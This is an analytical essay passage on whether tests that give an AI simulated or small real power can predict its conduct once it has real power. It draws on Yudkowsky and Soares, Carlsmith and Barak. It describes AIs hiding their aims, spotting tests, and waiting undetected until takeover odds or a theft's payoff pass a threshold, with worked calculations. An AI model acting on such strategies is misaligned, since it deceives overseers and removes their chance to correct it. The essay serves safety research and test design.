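Bob's test fails because he knows how little power he has. A simulated-power test would make him believe that he commanded the army. Yudkowsky and Soares raise two objections to such a test. Developers could try to give an AI in the laboratory the state of mind they expect it to have when it can really take over, but they would be relying on an untested theory of how the AI thinks. And an AI that falls for a fake weapon is less capable than the one that will later have a real one. Being told that you have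 a weapon also differs from having built it yourself and understanding it in detail.

The second reply is more damaging because the single-moment claim compares agents with the same policy, and a much more capable successor may have a different one. If it does, even a perfect replica would give results only about the agent the tester fooled.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers with a strong theory sometimes succeed at the first attempt, as with some space probes. But even a strong theory can fail in new conditions. Newton's laws predicted almost everything astronomers could see, and a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit was one of the few signs that the laws would fail at very high speeds.

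This argument shows that good conduct under simulated power might not carry over to real power, but not how likely that failure is. A commenter in an online discussion of the book points out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Anyone who expects good conduct not to carry over therefore has to say which difference between the two situations matters. Another participant answers that an AI confident of winning has an incentive to rebel that other AIs mostly lack. That is a difference in believed power, which a tester can try to reproduce.

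Another of the book's supplements, *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, rejects a proposal to restrain an AI by keeping it unsure whether it has left the simulation. It argues that an AI would have many ways to find out, and that today's AIs can often tell when someone is testing them. The incidents of 2026 suggest a different objection, since thinking that nothing was real seems to have made some models less careful.

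### Carlsmith's indirect evidence

Carlsmith agrees that nobody can safely give an AI real power just to see what it does, which is why he calls the problem "generalization without room for mistakes". But he is confident that his best friend, who has never had the chance to kill him, wouldn't do it if he could. He thinks developers could come to have similar grounds for trusting an AI.

He separates giving an AI new options from making it more capable. A kind and honest person who is given the chance to kill you and take your money is less predictable if they have first taken a drug that greatly increases their intelligence. So developers should increase an AI's capabilities only while it has no dangerous options, and test it again before giving it any. The AI they tested would then be the one that receives the power, which partly answers Yudkowsky and Soares. This approach becomes harder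 as AIs become more capable, because they can find dangerous options in more places.

To show how safe tests can support a prediction about a new case, Carlsmith imagines an AI that has never met a fan of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. In every task it can press a button for extra computing power, so it always has some reason to press it. Developers train it not to, but keep fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills out of the training. They then check whether the AI leaves the button alone when it first meets each group. If it does, they have good reason to expect the same with Dolphins fans.

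This works because Dolphins fans are much like Jets fans. But controlling a country may not be much like controlling a payroll, and Carlsmith says the move to dangerous options may differ from every change that developers can study safely.

The prediction also assumes that the AI isn't deliberately misleading its developers. Carlsmith considers this the hardest assumption to secure, because an AI that is hiding its aims tries to behave like a safe one. Developers may therefore need to supplement behavioural tests with tools that work on the AI's internals. They might add random noise to its internal activity in the hope of disrupting the concealment. Or they might change its beliefs about the world directly, which he compares to inducing a convincing hallucination instead of building an elaborate stage set.

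### Real power in growing amounts

In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, argues that no single moment divides Before from After. He says AI systems improve gradually, and companies keep giving them longer and more important jobs. In his version of the example, there are many generations of Bob, who start as interns and later manage teams. One might become the real mayor of a town, then run a province. Each job shows how a Bob uses power he actually has.

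Barak finds it unlikely that every Bob would hide his intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. If alignment is failing, he expects to see increasingly large failures long before one that kills everyone. He admits that people might explain these failures away, but says that humanity would then have had many chances and missed them all.

The incidents of 2026 fit both his prediction and his worry. Models with real access did limited harm, and researchers learned a good deal from it, but in its first account Anthropic missed the recklessness that it found in its second.

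In reply to Barak, Yudkowsky wrote that the gap is between failures that people can learn from and failure that "kills the observer". Gradual progress from one to the other doesn't remove the need to generalise across that gap.

A small calculation shows how gradual grants could mislead. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of being caught if it steals, and values its future access at $1 million. It steals when:

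0.8 × amount > 0.2 × $1,000,000

Suppose an agent's threshold for stealing is $250,000. If a company gives it real control of $500, then $5,000, then $50,000, it will behave exactly like an honest bookkeeper, but it will take the money when it controls $500,000.

A commenter on Barak's post describes a similar threshold for a takeover. An AI's chance of success rises by one percentage point a day, the AI knows this, and it will act at 23%. For 22 days, its developers see nothing wrong. If they made it overestimate its chance by five points, it would act on day 18. The developers would discover the problem five days sooner but still face an 18% chance of losing control. In an ideal simulated-power test, the AI would believe its chance was 23% when it was really close to zero.

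Barak replied that there will be many copies of many AIs, and that if they all made this calculation, some would be caught. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, asked what would happen if the AIs had the same aims, so that an early one was content to let a later one take over. They might all learn to wait undetected long before any of them could win, and researchers could then study only the ones too weak to hide.

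One of Barak's co-authors on a paper about scheming also disagreed with him. This researcher expects the rate of observed misbehaviour to fall to zero as models get better at recognising tests and receive more safety training, and expects this to look like progress.

### The three positions and the three gaps

None of these positions deals fully with partial belief. Testers who grant real power don't need to stage a scene, but the agent may still doubt that the power is real, as the models did in 2026. Its behaviour is then evidence of how it acts when it thinks it is in a drill. Altering an AI's picture of the world, as Carlsmith suggests, could produce firmer belief, but researchers would have to learn to do it without changing the AI in other ways, which current steering methods often fail to do. Yudkowsky and Soares expect highly capable AIs to recognise staged scenes, but this is a prediction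 about future systems.

The case against generalising from small grants of power is strongest when the signs of greater power can't be faked. An AI given $500 has all the real evidence that it controls $500, but no evidence that it could defeat everyone. An AI that had built its own escape route and checked each step would have evidence that no earlier grant provided. Carlsmith's comparisons would still help if the AI had no plan to wait for such evidence, but developers would have to establish separately that it had no such plan.

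Continuity gives the best evidence about consequences over many steps. A year of real bookkeeping includes real suppliers and real mistakes, along with any changes in how the agent treats its power. But it is evidence only about that amount of power, and the next model may be more capable. Carlsmith likewise warns that safe studies of whether power corrupts an AI may miss some of the effects of great power.

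When an agent's power and abilities grow in small steps, its past behaviour is useful evidence about how it will behave at the next step. For an agent that could overpower everyone, nobody can quantify the distance between belief states, so the rule gives no useful limit on how much its conduct could change. Yudkowsky and Soares are right about that, but it doesn't mean the agent's conduct will change.

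### Improving the inference

Testers would do better to make the agent equally confident that the accounts are real on the replica and on the live system. They usually try to match the replica's script to the live system instead. To match confidence, they could measure how much the agent will give up to learn whether the accounts are real on each system, then adjust the replica until the two measurements agree. A slightly untidy replica might match the live system's measurement better than a faithful one.

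She should also change one cue at a time. If she runs the same scene with and without an untidy list of suppliers and the rate of misuse stays the same, she needn't worry much about that difference between the replica and the live system. If she changes five cues together, the effects of two of them may cancel out.

Tests should last about as long as the real job, and the tester should check the agent's credence along the way. She can do this by copying the agent at intervals and questioning only the copies, so that her questions don't make the original suspicious.

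Small grants of real authority can show whether an agent behaves the same way with a replica as with the real thing. The tester might give some copies of an agent a real account containing $500 and others a replica of it. Misuse may be too rare to compare, since she would need about 2,300 runs with each account to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between misuse rates of 1% and 2%. For a more common act, such as checking payees, she would need only about 360 runs with each account to have the same chance of detecting a difference between checking 60% and 70% of them.

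If copies of an agent behave alike with a real $500 account and a replica of it, a researcher can raise the replica's balance to $5 million and leave the real account at $500. Her results at $5 million will then deserve more trust than results from a replica that nobody has checked against a real account. But an agent that accepts a fake $500 without question may examine a fake $5 million much more closely.
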